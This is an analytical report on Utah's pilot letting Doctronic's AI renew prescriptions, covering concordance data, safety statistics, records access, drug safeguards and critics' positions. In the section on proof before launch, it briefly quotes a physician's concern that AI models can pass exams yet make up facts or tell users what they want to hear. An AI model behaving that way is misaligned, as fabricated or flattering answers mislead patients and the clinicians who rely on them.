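Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If the company could identify exactly the nine unnecessary escalations in every 100 requests, recommended renewals would rise from 72 to 81 with no added risk. In practice, a less cautious system would probably also approve some requests that it should have escalated. If it approved just two of the 19 requests that were rightly escalated, the number of renewals that neither physician would accept could rise from two to four.

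The May figures would no longer describe the system after such a change. Doctronic could have its physicians test the new version on the old cases, but another period of advance review would be more convincing.

### How serious were the disagreements?

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had analyzed the cases where its system and the physicians disagreed. The company used the published scoring method and rated every case it reported as "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk".

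Rating the seriousness of each disagreement is more useful than the concordance rate alone. A physician who wants a more recent cholesterol test and one who suspects internal bleeding would both count as disagreeing with the system, but the second disagreement matters far more. Reassuringly, none of the early cases got a high rating.

However, Doctronic did the rating itself, and OAIP did not give the method or the number of cases in each category. It is also unclear whether Doctronic included unnecessary escalations. These make up about nine of the 15 disagreements in every 100 requests, and they carry little medical risk because the patient only has to wait for a doctor. If Doctronic included them, most of its ratings would have been low even if some of the mistaken renewals were fairly dangerous.

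The ratings also came from the first two monthly reports. OAIP later told the board that the risk levels were "generally mild" but gave no more detail.

### What "no serious incidents" can establish

In the same update, OAIP said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is more reassuring if there were many renewals, because a rare harm may not appear in a small sample.

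Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, an event that has not occurred in *n* cases could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*. Suppose a serious incident follows a proportion *p* of renewals. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent renewals is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out values of *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

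The table applies the rule to several sample sizes. The last column shows how many serious incidents would occur each year at the highest plausible rate if Doctronic renewed 20,000 prescriptions a year. The company's founders have talked about reaching tens of thousands of patients.

| Renewals without a serious incident | Highest plausible rate | Incidents in 20,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 | 240 |
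| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 | 60 |
| 2,250 | 0.13%, or 1 in 750 | 27 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 2 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be close to zero. But a group of medicines can leave Phase One after 250 cases, and even if none of those led to serious harm, that would not rule out a rate most doctors would find alarming. Even 1,000 such cases would leave a wide range of rates possible. To show that serious incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 renewals, Doctronic would need about 30,000 cases without one.

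The rule also assumes the cases are independent, but many patients renew two or three medicines. Three renewals for one patient provide less information than renewals for three different patients, so the real limits are somewhat higher than those in the table.

A larger difficulty is that people can only report incidents they notice. If a patient's kidney function slowly declined on lisinopril, her doctor might discover it months later without knowing that Doctronic had renewed the drug. At the time of OAIP's update, the service had been running for about three months, roughly as long as one 90-day supply lasts.

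Finally, every renewal in Phase One needed a physician's approval. The clean record therefore reflects the system and the physicians together, and the physicians may have prevented incidents. If the May rates held in Phase Two, the first physician would question about 90 of every 1,000 renewals the system had already sent, and neither physician would accept about 30 of those. Most of these patients would probably come to no harm, since a physician who wants another laboratory result hasn't necessarily found a dangerous prescription.

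### The 2025 study of urgent care

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), which the company cited in its proposal to the state. The study compared the company's AI with clinicians who saw the same patients in 500 online urgent-care visits. All eight authors, including Pavelle and Oskowitz, owned shares in Doctronic.

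The visits took place in the first week of March 2025. Each patient first described the problem to the AI in a text chat. The AI then wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician received this note, spoke to the patient by video and wrote a separate note. The researchers had a language model from OpenAI compare the two notes without telling it which was which.

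The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 405 of the 500 visits, or 81%. The treatment plans were compatible in 496, or 99.2%. A physician then reviewed 97 pairs of notes in which the top diagnoses had appeared to differ, and preferred the AI's note in 35 and the clinician's in nine. In 36 others the diagnoses turned out to be the same, and in the last 17 the physician could not tell which note was better. The review was not blind, because the physician could easily recognize the AI's notes by their style.

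Hayat and colleagues acknowledged several other weaknesses. They did not follow patients to learn which diagnoses were correct, so their results "show agreement, not accuracy". The clinicians may have agreed with the AI partly because they had its note in advance. The comparison relied heavily on another language model, which could have made errors.

One example in the appendix shows why matching plans may be a weak test. A 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. The AI's top diagnosis was a viral infection. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep throat, a detail missing from the AI's note, and treated the woman for strep. The language model classified the diagnoses as different but the plans as compatible, presumably because the AI had suggested an antibiotic if a test confirmed strep. A plan that covers several possible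 diagnoses is fairly likely to overlap with whatever the clinician chooses.

The renewal system cannot hedge in this way, because it must either renew the drug or escalate the case. Its task also differs from the one in the study, which compared diagnoses and plans for urgent-care complaints. The most common problems were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, and the median patient was 39. About half the patients had at least two chronic conditions, but the study did not test whether the AI could recognize that someone should stop taking a blood pressure drug after two years.

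The study provides some evidence that Doctronic's AI can take a useful medical history, which both tasks require. It provides little evidence of how often the system would renew a drug the patient should no longer take.

The figure of 99.2% has nevertheless influenced the debate about renewals. Axios reported that the Department of Commerce had described the AI's "prescription recommendations" as matching those of doctors in more than 99% of cases. That number most likely comes from this study. The rate in the pilot, which did concern renewals, was 91%.

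### Evidence of benefits

The published results contain almost nothing on whether the pilot helps patients or saves doctors time, because OAIP and Doctronic agreed to focus on safety data first. They plan to add economic and public health results later, including effects on different groups of patients.

OAIP has heard anecdotally that the system gives immediate answers and sometimes takes a fuller medical history. Some pharmacists found it convenient when a patient needed a new authorization. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", which suggests patients like the service. But many have several prescriptions, which they would have had to renew somewhere, so repeat use does not show that they would otherwise have missed doses.

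Pavelle also attributed about 30% of the problem of patients not taking their medicines to "friction" in getting a prescription. That figure includes patients who cannot afford the drug, so it is not a useful estimate of the pilot's potential.

The May figures suggest how much work the system might eventually save. If it sent the 72 recommended renewals in every 100 without advance review, physicians would still handle 28 escalations, nine of them unnecessary. In Phase One, physicians review all 100 and then review about six of them again, so they still decide every renewal, though the system questions the patients for them.

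### The independent evaluation

In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, pointed out that there were no plans for an independent evaluation or for sharing the findings publicly. The state has since published the May figures and told the medical board that an independent evaluation had been "initiated".

The third-party validation that the state listed among its improvements to the pilot could be much narrower than a full evaluation. An auditor could confirm that Doctronic's physicians had agreed with 91% of the recommendations without checking whether they were right to agree. A full evaluation would need outside clinicians to judge the cases themselves, ideally with medical records that the system did not have. OAIP has not said publicly which kind it commissioned.

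In August, Fierce Healthcare still described the independent review as something the state had initiated. Neither the review's results nor the evaluator's identity appears to be public. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has since brought in outside evaluators for its newer medical pilots.

No newer figures on Doctronic's renewals seem to be available. Yesil (2026) still cited the rates of 91% and 97% in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* on 12 October, and cautioned that agreement in a retrospective review does not prove that automated renewals prevent harm over time.

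The missing evaluation matters for the decision on Phase Two. The American College of Physicians has urged the medical board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is "clear, independently validated evidence" that they are safe and effective. The May figures cannot meet that standard because they come from the company's own reviewers. If OAIP has better evidence from the outside evaluator, it could publish the results and the number of cases before it lets the system send renewals without a physician's approval.

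## Can the system renew safely without the patient's medical record?

Doctronic's physicians questioned roughly 9% of the renewals the system recommended, because they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Much of that information would be in the patient's electronic health record (EHR), the clinical history that a clinic or hospital keeps. The system instead uses a Surescripts prescription history and the patient's answers in the chat.

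In a 6 May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) considered making access to the patient's record a condition of the pilot, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records. Leaving this optional is reasonable for an allergy spray but much harder to defend for a blood thinner, and OAIP proposed stricter rules for several such drugs in the same memo.

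### What the system cannot see

OAIP called the Surescripts history "a fill record" and the EHR "a clinical narrative". The Surescripts history shows which drug a patient received, at what dose and when, but not why a doctor chose the drug or what has happened to the patient since.

| Information | From Surescripts and the chat | From a full health record |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Whether the patient says she has had a blood test | The result, with earlier results for comparison |
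| Blood pressure | Home readings, if she has a cuff | Readings from each visit |
| New diagnoses | Those she mentions | The clinic's list, which might include kidney disease, bipolar disorder or a pregnancy |
| A drug that a doctor recently stopped | The old prescription, which may still look active | The visit note or hospital discharge summary |

The last row shows a gap in the Surescripts check. The system looks for a newer prescription, but a doctor who stops a drug often has no reason to write one.

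A missing diagnosis can matter just as much. Sertraline, which is on the formulary, can trigger mania in someone with bipolar disorder, so a doctor who learned of that diagnosis would reconsider the drug. Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist interviewed for Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), objected in particular to AI renewals of psychiatric drugs because a sudden life event may call for a change in treatment. The record would help in that case only if the patient had already told a clinician about the event.

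Health records have gaps too. A clinic may not know that a patient buys ibuprofen at the supermarket, or that a hospital in another city treated her last month. Doctronic's system asks about other medicines and recent illnesses, so it may learn things missing from the record. The safest renewal would use both the record and the patient's answers.

### A renewal that goes wrong

Consider a hypothetical man who takes 5 mg of apixaban twice a day because an irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke. Under the drug's US label, a patient with his condition should take half that dose if he meets at least two of three criteria: he is 80 or older, he weighs 60 kg or less, or his creatinine is at least 1.5 mg/dL. (Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.)

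The man weighs 75 kg. He turned 80 in March, and a blood test in June put his creatinine at 1.6, up from 1.2 a year earlier. So he meets two of the criteria. But he missed the appointment at which his doctor would have lowered the dose.

In July he asks Doctronic for a renewal. Surescripts returns the prescription for 5 mg and nothing newer. He reports no bleeding and feels no different, since a modest loss of kidney function rarely causes symptoms. When the system asks about laboratory tests, he truthfully says he had one in June. Schedule B of the contract published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the system to ask whether patients have completed the tests they need, but it does not mention the results.

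The system could reasonably recommend another 90 days at 5 mg, and a physician with the same information could reasonably approve it. The man would then keep taking twice the recommended dose of a drug whose main danger is bleeding.

With access to his record, the system could find the creatinine result of 1.6 and escalate the case. Even without the record, a well-designed system would have his age from the identity check and could require his creatinine result. A colleague at his own doctor's office might make the same mistake by approving the renewal without opening his chart, but would have access to it.

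### The comparison with ordinary practice

OAIP's main argument against requiring records is that American clinicians often prescribe without them. A requirement would hold Doctronic to "a standard not currently met by several conventional channels", and officials gave four examples.

- *Queued renewals.* In many primary care practices, requests go into a queue, and a covering clinician approves them with little review of recent tests or changes in the patient's health.
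- *Telehealth.* Online services have for years renewed long-term medicines for patients whom their clinicians do not otherwise treat and whose records they usually lack.
- *Emergency refills.* Most states let a pharmacist supply more of a long-term medicine when the prescriber cannot be reached. Utah pharmacists may dispense 30 days' supply, or the quantity last dispensed, of a non-controlled medicine that the patient is using and the pharmacy has on file. They do not need the prescriber's authorization.
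- *Emergency departments and urgent care.* Clinicians there often rely on Surescripts or on what the patient remembers.

Prescribing without a full record is common, as OAIP says, but that does not make it safe. The officials themselves described queued renewals as a source of medication errors and acknowledged that there is little national data on how carefully clinicians review each request. Queued renewals are the closest match to what Doctronic does, so the comparison with existing practice does little to show that Doctronic's renewals are safe.

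OAIP also pointed out that records move poorly between organizations, even though 96% of acute care hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians had certified EHR systems by 2021. This is a much bigger obstacle for Doctronic, which is always outside the organization that holds the record, than for a practice renewing its own patient's prescription, because the practice already has the chart.

Emergency refills also differ in that they tide a patient over until someone can reach the prescriber, while Doctronic's renewals take the prescriber's place. The pharmacist also has better information than the chatbot. David Nau, a professor of pharmacy administration at Ohio Northern University, told Drug Topics that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, which Doctronic's system cannot do. Because the AI system knows less about the patient, he argued, pharmacists'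 power to renew prescriptions should be no narrower than the system's.

Telehealth is a fairer comparison, because the clinician is also remote and usually has no chart. If Utah accepts telehealth renewals, it needs a reason to demand more of Doctronic. One possible reason is that an error in the system's rules could affect every patient who takes a particular drug. OAIP did not discuss this, and it cited only one article on telehealth practice, from 2016.

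The officials conceded that their comparison was "not a complete defense of the Doctronic model", noting that emergency physicians can examine a patient and that a local pharmacist may remember the patient. They also wrote that records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. Whether a dose still suits the patient depends on changes that "neither a single Surescripts pull nor a single AI-mediated interaction reliably captures".

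The medical board had made a similar point in April, when it wrote that every renewal requires reassessment. The state replied that the system's assessment mirrors a clinician's. Two weeks later, OAIP accepted that the assessment can miss some of the information a clinician would want most.

### Three options

OAIP set out three policies.

| Option | What happens on the patient's first or second visit to the platform |
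|---|---|
| A. Require access | Doctronic retrieves the patient's record through a recognized exchange network, or the patient has a free telehealth appointment with a Doctronic clinician, who starts a new record. Otherwise the system may not renew. |
| B. Encourage access | Doctronic recommends sharing the record or having the free appointment. The patient may decline, and the company records the reason. |
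| C. Change nothing | The pilot continues without a new condition. |

The office recommended Option B. It worried that Option A would turn away people who have no regular doctor, and who may need the service most. Estimates of the share of American adults without a regular doctor range from 9.7% to about 25%, and one source gives 22.1% for Utah.

But those figures greatly overstate how many people Option A would exclude, because someone without a regular doctor could still get a renewal after a free telehealth appointment. Option A would turn away only people whose records Doctronic could not retrieve and who refused the appointment, and nobody knows how many people that is.

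Option A, the "Hard EHR Requirement", would also protect patients less than its name suggests. A telehealth appointment does not produce a creatinine result, and although the clinician might order a blood test, the option does not require one. The new record would begin with the same history that the patient had given the chatbot. Someone who has not seen a doctor in three years may have no recent record to retrieve. Such a patient needs an examination and perhaps a blood test, and neither A nor B guarantees them.

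A loophole in Option B lets Doctronic wait until the second visit to recommend sharing the record, so a new patient could receive a 90-day supply before getting that recommendation.

None of the options requires Doctronic to send information back to the patient's own doctor. If the apixaban patient's doctor finally reached him and prescribed 2.5 mg, she might not know he had just received three months of 5 mg tablets.

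OAIP's last argument for Option B was that the remaining risks were limited and the value of the pilot's data would probably outweigh them. The data would show how safely an AI system renews prescriptions and why patients decline to share records. Because current patients take the risk while future patients and lawmakers would get most of the benefit, the argument depends heavily on the risk being small.

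### Drugs that need blood tests

OAIP thought the risk was small largely because of the formulary. It wrote that the list had "already excluded the medications for which a comprehensive EHR would matter most", including drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

The rest of the memo contradicts this. To explain why records are useful, officials cited kidney tests for metformin, liver tests for statins, and thyroid tests, all of which matter for drugs on the formulary. Later in the memo, they proposed that Doctronic have current laboratory values on file for patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, and a blood test for those taking chlorthalidone. All four drugs are also on the formulary. Even if the officials meant to exclude only drugs that need frequent blood tests, such as warfarin, many of the remaining drugs still need a test once or twice a year.

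OAIP also relied on the physicians who review every renewal in Phase One. They can ask for a missing test, and the pilot's results suggest that they do, but they do not have the patient's chart either. OAIP did not explain why Option B would still be safe enough in Phase Two.

The case for Option B is much stronger for drugs such as cetirizine, an allergy medicine, or folic acid. A full record would rarely change the decision to renew them, and requiring one would mostly inconvenience the patient. The sensible policy is to set the requirement drug by drug, and OAIP's proposals for the higher-risk drugs partly do this.

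### The higher-risk drugs

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about particular drugs by April. OAIP sorted these into concerns about drugs for irregular heartbeats, about bleeding from blood thinners, and about the dangers of steroids and diuretics when records are incomplete. After consulting clinical experts, OAIP proposed the following safeguards.

| Drug | Proposed safeguard | Publicly confirmed? |
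|---|---|---|
| Flecainide | Remove it from the formulary | Yes |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Ask about bleeding and other warning signs before each renewal. Limit the first supply to 30 days, require a physician visit at about day 90, and have a physician review the case twice a year. Keep current laboratory values on file. | No |
| Prednisone and similar steroids | Never renew a short course automatically. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months. | No |
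| Chlorthalidone | Have a basic blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal, and require a physician visit at day 90. | No |

Flecainide controls an irregular heartbeat, but in someone who has had a heart attack it can cause a fatal one. A patient might have had a heart attack since the original prescription, so an old label doesn't reliably show whether the drug is still safe. OAIP proposed removing flecainide and other drugs of the same kind, but flecainide was the only one on the formulary listed for irregular heartbeats. It had been removed by July, when an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer mentioned the removal of a drug for irregular heartbeats. The board members' objections very likely contributed to the removal.

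OAIP has also removed butalbital, a sedative the formulary listed in a combination headache tablet. It did not mention the drug in the memo and has not explained the decision. Butalbital can cause dependence, and frequent use can make headaches worse. Federal rules exempt the combination on Doctronic's list from the usual controls on such sedatives, so the tablet complied with the pilot's ban on controlled substances, though arguably not with its purpose. Fierce Healthcare counted 191 drugs in August, one fewer than the original list, so OAIP probably removed butalbital after flecainide.

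For the blood thinners, the system would ask about unusual bruising, black stools, blood in the urine, coughing up blood, and cuts that bleed for a long time. It would also ask about signs of bleeding in the brain, painkillers such as ibuprofen that the patient has recently started taking, and any recent or planned procedures. A single "yes" would send the case to a physician. These questions partly answer the concern of Alan Smith, the medical board's chair, about stomach ulcers, since a bleeding ulcer often turns stools black. They would not help a patient who had not noticed the change or did not want to mention it. (An outside security test also found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy judged that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.)

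The man with a creatinine of 1.6 would pass the bleeding questions, so his safety would depend on the laboratory requirement. OAIP's wording does not make clear whether Doctronic must have the results before the first renewal or only by the later reviews. The system would catch the wrong dose at once if it had the results before the first renewal, but otherwise he might take that dose for three months. OAIP also did not say where the results would come from if a patient declined to share his record. The patient might upload a laboratory report, or a Doctronic physician might order a new test.

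At the day 90 visit, the physician would also have to check that the patient still needs clopidogrel, which doctors often prescribe for a limited time, for example after placing a stent in an artery. A system that only asks whether a drug is working could easily keep renewing one that the patient should have finished.

Prednisone raises a similar problem. Many patients take it for a week or two, in decreasing doses, to treat a flare of asthma or arthritis. A patient whose symptoms return might photograph the old bottle and ask for more when she needs a new assessment. OAIP therefore proposed that the system never renew a short course by itself. Long-term use can raise blood sugar, weaken bones and suppress the body's own steroid production, so the physician would check for all three.

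Chlorthalidone can lower potassium and sodium to dangerous levels, often without early symptoms. A basic blood test would reveal this.

OAIP's list of safeguards has some odd omissions. It does not mention ticagrelor, which is on the formulary and is at least as likely as clopidogrel to cause bleeding. Chlorthalidone is the only diuretic on the list, although the formulary also includes furosemide, torsemide and hydrochlorothiazide, which can all disturb potassium levels. Spironolactone can raise potassium, especially in someone who also takes lisinopril. The officials probably started with the drugs that board members had criticized and did not apply the same test to the rest of the formulary.

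Stricter rules can also harm patients. Suddenly stopping apixaban raises a patient's risk of a stroke, and suddenly stopping long-term prednisone can make a patient dangerously ill. If a patient on either drug runs out on a Friday evening and has no recent blood test, refusing the renewal could be worse than allowing a few more weeks at the old dose. One compromise, based on Utah's rule on emergency refills, would be for a physician to approve a short supply while the patient gets the test.

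### Which changes are in force?

Only the removal of flecainide and butalbital is certain. In its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah listed "[i]mproved EHR and continuity of care requirements" and a clearer process for certain drugs among the improvements to the pilot. This suggests that Doctronic has adopted some form of Option B and at least some of the drug safeguards. But the slides give no details, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists neither change among the contract amendments in its FAQ.

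OAIP could have imposed both without amending the contract, because Doctronic must follow any safeguards the office prescribes. If it did, the visits at day 60 and day 90 would give some patients the fixed intervals that the original agreement lacks. The drug safeguards will matter most if the blood thinners reach Phase Two. Until OAIP publishes the rules, neither the board nor a patient on apixaban can tell whether Doctronic must check a kidney test before renewing the drug.

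There are also no public figures on how many patients have shared their records or declined to. Those figures would show whether Option A would turn many people away. OAIP listed learning why patients decline as one of the main benefits of Option B.

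## What do physicians' groups, consumer advocates and scholars want changed?

In a letter of 13 May to OAIP's director, Zach Boyd, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) asked Utah to stop the pilot. Most of the pilot's outside critics have not asked for that. Six weeks later, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, asked the medical board to resist autonomous renewals. It did not ask the board to end the pilot. The American Medical Association wants a patient's own physician to direct any such system.

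In one academic article, Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello would let the pilot continue under conditions. In another, Sara Gerke of the University of Illinois, writing with Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen, is more skeptical. The table shows what each position would mean for Phase Two, when renewals would go out before a physician has read them.

| Critic | Main demand | Could Phase Two begin? |
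|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | Suspend the pilot during a review | No, and probably not after the review either |
| AMA | Put the treating physician in charge | Only under that physician's direction |
| ACP | No autonomous renewals without independent evidence | Perhaps, once the evidence exists |
| Gerke and colleagues | Keep clinicians involved and settle the FDA's role | At most for a narrow range of uses |
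| Mello | Stronger oversight, reporting and accountability | Apparently, under those conditions |

### The case for a halt

Public Citizen agrees with the board that a renewal takes medical judgment. It also worries that physicians' checks on the system could become a formality, because employers in busy settings press professionals to approve AI recommendations quickly. The pilot's first results are some evidence against this, since Doctronic's physicians questioned 9% of the recommended renewals. But the pilot was small, and the pressure would grow with the number of patients.

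Public Citizen also asked OAIP to adopt five principles for medical AI. The pilot already meets parts of some, because Doctronic must tell patients that they are using AI and must log each decision. The first principle is much harder to meet, because it requires a licensed clinician who "meaningfully reviews patient-specific circumstances" to take responsibility for every renewal. In Phase Three, physicians would read at most about one renewal in ten, and even a perfect safety record would not satisfy the principle. So although Public Citizen asked only for a suspension pending review, its principles would probably rule out autonomous renewals permanently.

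Robert Steinbrook, a physician who directs health research at Public Citizen, wants state medical boards, not commerce departments, to decide how AI enters clinical practice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Drug Prescribing*, Steinbrook (2026) also objects that Doctronic misleads consumers by calling its chatbot an "AI doctor". In Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, the group and ten other organizations, including a teachers' union and the National Association of Social Workers, have since urged the Federation of State Medical Boards to press boards across the country to oppose these systems.

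The best reply to the call for a halt came from one of the Utah board's two public members, a historian at Brigham Young University who did not sign the April letter. The member wrote in Deseret News (2026) that a supervised pilot can reveal problems early. On this view, the board should oversee the pilot rather than end it before it has produced any evidence. This is awkward for Public Citizen, which complains that there is little independent evidence on such systems, because a suspension would stop the pilot from producing it. However, the pilot yields independent evidence only if someone outside Doctronic examines the cases.

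The historian also expects AI to compete with doctors and reduce their profits. If it does, a board made up mostly of clinicians would be ruling on its members' competitors. Steinbrook does not address this problem.

### A physician for every renewal

The ACP argues that a renewal request can be when a clinician notices that a patient is getting worse. It gives little weight to how often physicians agree with Doctronic's system. It wants evaluators to check whether the system misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or performs worse for groups that medicine has historically served badly. It also wants peer-reviewed evidence from representative patients and a way for clinicians to report near misses as well as injuries.

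The ACP is less clear about what it would accept afterwards. Its conditions for autonomous renewals include "appropriate physician oversight", which could mean involving a physician in each case, although the renewals would then not be autonomous. If reviewing a monthly sample is enough, the ACP is fairly close to the state's plan and disagrees mainly about how much proof must come first.

Matthew Allen, a medical student from Cedar City, answered this kind of criticism in January in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah's willingness to test AI in health care, rather than fear it* (2026). He wrote that many patients get a long wait and a short visit, while skeptics seem to assume that a patient who doesn't use AI will see a well-rested doctor who knows her whole history. Allen would compare the AI system with the care people actually receive, which the ACP does not include among its tests. That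 comparison matters, but it requires error rates for both ordinary renewals and Doctronic's, and officials have conceded that there is little national data on how carefully clinicians review requests.

The AMA's demand goes further than the ACP's. In June, delegates to its annual meeting directed it to lobby for new rules on autonomous AI, including AI that prescribes. According to *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026), such tools would have to respect continuity of care, have auditable safety data, and operate "at the direction of the treating physician". Taken literally, the last condition would end the pilot even in Phase One, because patients sign up for Doctronic without involving their own doctors, who cannot opt them out. The delegates presumably meant a doctor who knows the patient, though Doctronic might reply that its reviewing physician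 qualifies, since its terms of service now accept a physician–patient relationship.

The AMA's older policy, which the physician Roxanne Tyroch reprints in her proposed resolution, *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), is more flexible. It calls for a physician who can intervene in medical decisions "[w]ith few exceptions", and for physicians to step in earlier as the possible harm increases. That could justify lighter review for an allergy tablet than for a blood thinner. Tyroch wanted something stricter, a model law against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing. The directives Henry describes are milder and include a study of how regulators might license autonomous AI.

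A rule that depends on the treating physician does not help patients who don't have one, and they may need the pilot most. Supporters also question the doctors' motives. In an Associated Press story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI, attributed the resistance to economic interests and fears about jobs. Doctors do have such interests, but they could still be right about the risk of bleeding ulcers. AI renewals could also spare them work, and Mello notes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that doctors are not paid for renewing prescriptions by email.

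Utah's medical association has moved toward a more practical position. In April its chief executive, Michelle McOmber, told MedPage Today that the pilot was "completely inappropriate", partly because the original prescriber might be liable for a bad renewal. That concern looks misplaced, because under Doctronic's terms each renewal is the work of a physician in its affiliated practice. At the Utah Medical Board's June meeting, McOmber still opposed replacing care with AI but suggested setting guidelines for what AI can do now, then expanding slowly into other areas, according to the board.

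Some pharmacists would accept roughly what happens in Phase One. Nilesh Desai, chief pharmacy officer at the University of Miami's medical school, said in Pharmacy Times' *AI Prescription Refills Spark Debate Over Safety* (2026) that AI could gather information and identify exceptions while qualified professionals oversee the decision. The National Community Pharmacists Association prefers to "wait and see". It told MedPage Today that the state should also measure whether the pilot fragments care or adds to polypharmacy (taking many drugs at once, some perhaps unnecessary).

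### Review that starts complete and then shrinks

Physicians check every decision while few patients use the service, but 5–10% of renewals once many do. Public Citizen warns that human review then becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The Next Web (2026) wrote that the first phase "sounds rigorous" but that Phase Three is the operational phase.

A rough calculation supports them. If 20,000 patients each renewed one prescription under the original contract, physicians would review the first 1,250 renewals and between about 940 and 1,875 of the remaining 18,750, which together make up 11–16% of the total. Only the first 250 patients would be sure of a physician's approval before their medicine went out. The later rule, which requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, raises these numbers but doesn't change the pattern.

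Under the contract, physicians review another 1,000 patients' renewals after the system has sent them, so physician review drops less steeply than critics sometimes suggest. Gerke and her colleagues' paper apparently leaves out this stage. According to University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Autonomous AI-based drug prescribing rife with potential problems*, they describe a system with no human oversight of individual renewals after the first 250.

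The main counterargument is that doctors earn trust in much the same way. A supervisor checks nearly everything a new resident does, then checks less as the resident proves reliable, and nobody considers the early supervision a sham. Permanently reviewing every renewal would also save physicians little time. The reviews might become less careful too, because a doctor who agrees with the system in nine cases out of ten could easily stop reading closely. The ACP calls this "automation bias" and treats it as a reason for caution about AI, but it also weakens the case for relying on a physician's signature.

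The comparison with residents is imperfect. A resident passes examinations before treating anyone and advances when supervisors are satisfied. Doctronic's contract bases advancement on the number of cases and sets no passing score, although OAIP must approve each step. Software can also change after it has been accepted. Mello calls it "scope creep" when a company makes substantial changes through updates that get less scrutiny than the first version did. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, which might be such a change.

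The objection is therefore strong against reducing review after a fixed number of cases, but weaker against reducing it once an independent review has found that a particular version of the AI does well with a particular group of drugs.

### Proof before launch

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the pilot began. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) proposes that regulators license clinical AI much as states license doctors, with national standards and ongoing monitoring. He compares Utah's approach to American medicine before the Flexner Report of 1910, which exposed wide differences among medical schools and led to standard training. He thinks a written exam would not be enough, because AI models can pass one and still produce made-up facts or answers that match what users want to hear.

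No national body performs this role yet, and Bressman himself doubts that the FDA intends to. Patients could wait years for the standards. But Utah could have asked for a test without a national body. Before the launch, Doctronic could have run its system on past renewal requests and let outside physicians judge the results.

Gerke, Parikh and Cohen ask whether the pilot addresses the right problem. In their *New England Journal of Medicine* article, as excerpted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, they accept that automated refill programs have improved adherence to blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes drugs. But they add that automatic renewal does nothing about other causes of missed doses, such as complicated regimens. If the refill programs only dispensed more medicine under valid prescriptions, as "refill" suggests, they are also weaker evidence for renewals.

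They think autonomous renewal is unsuitable for drugs that need frequent dose changes and for patients whose condition can change rapidly. They also fear that open-ended renewals would replace the conversations in which doctors stop drugs that patients no longer need. The state's answer is a cap on renewals between visits, which would be more convincing if it were public.

Gerke concludes that "clinicians need to be in the loop" and that the FDA would typically have to authorize the system before launch if it counts as a medical device. The article does not oppose every use, however. University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal* quotes its authors as accepting possible benefits "in narrowly defined clinical contexts", which might leave room for a much shorter formulary.

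### Supporters and their conditions

Public Citizen cites Mello's article in support of its call for a suspension, but Mello did not ask for one. She described the pilot as well designed and wrote that it deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand". She argued that cuts to Medicaid and insurance subsidies will make it even harder for patients to see a prescriber. Her conditions were robust oversight, open reporting and clear responsibility for errors. She also worried that patients would miss the preventive care doctors provide at visits prompted by expiring prescriptions.

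The May figures, the independent evaluation and Doctronic's revised terms of service partly meet her conditions. Mello's concern about updates remains, as does the concern about losing preventive visits. Daniel Aaron and Christopher Robertson, two law professors who wrote about the pilot in *JAMA*, also worry about the loss of visits. MedPage Today quoted their warning that fewer encounters would give doctors fewer chances to spot other problems.

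State senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind the pilot, told Managed Healthcare Executive that it upholds the principle of "doctor, not device", with automation supporting rather than replacing human judgment. That description fits Phase One well but Phase Three badly. Most of the critics would like the state to keep to that principle.

Lance Downing, a Stanford physician, told the same magazine that renewing prescriptions was not "necessarily a risky or even impressive task". He welcomed anything that keeps people on their medicines when they cannot get an appointment. But he would object if AI became the default for people on Medicaid while wealthier patients kept their doctors. He also advised patients to ask who else pays the company, because a firm that sells to insurers might care more about drug spending than about patients.

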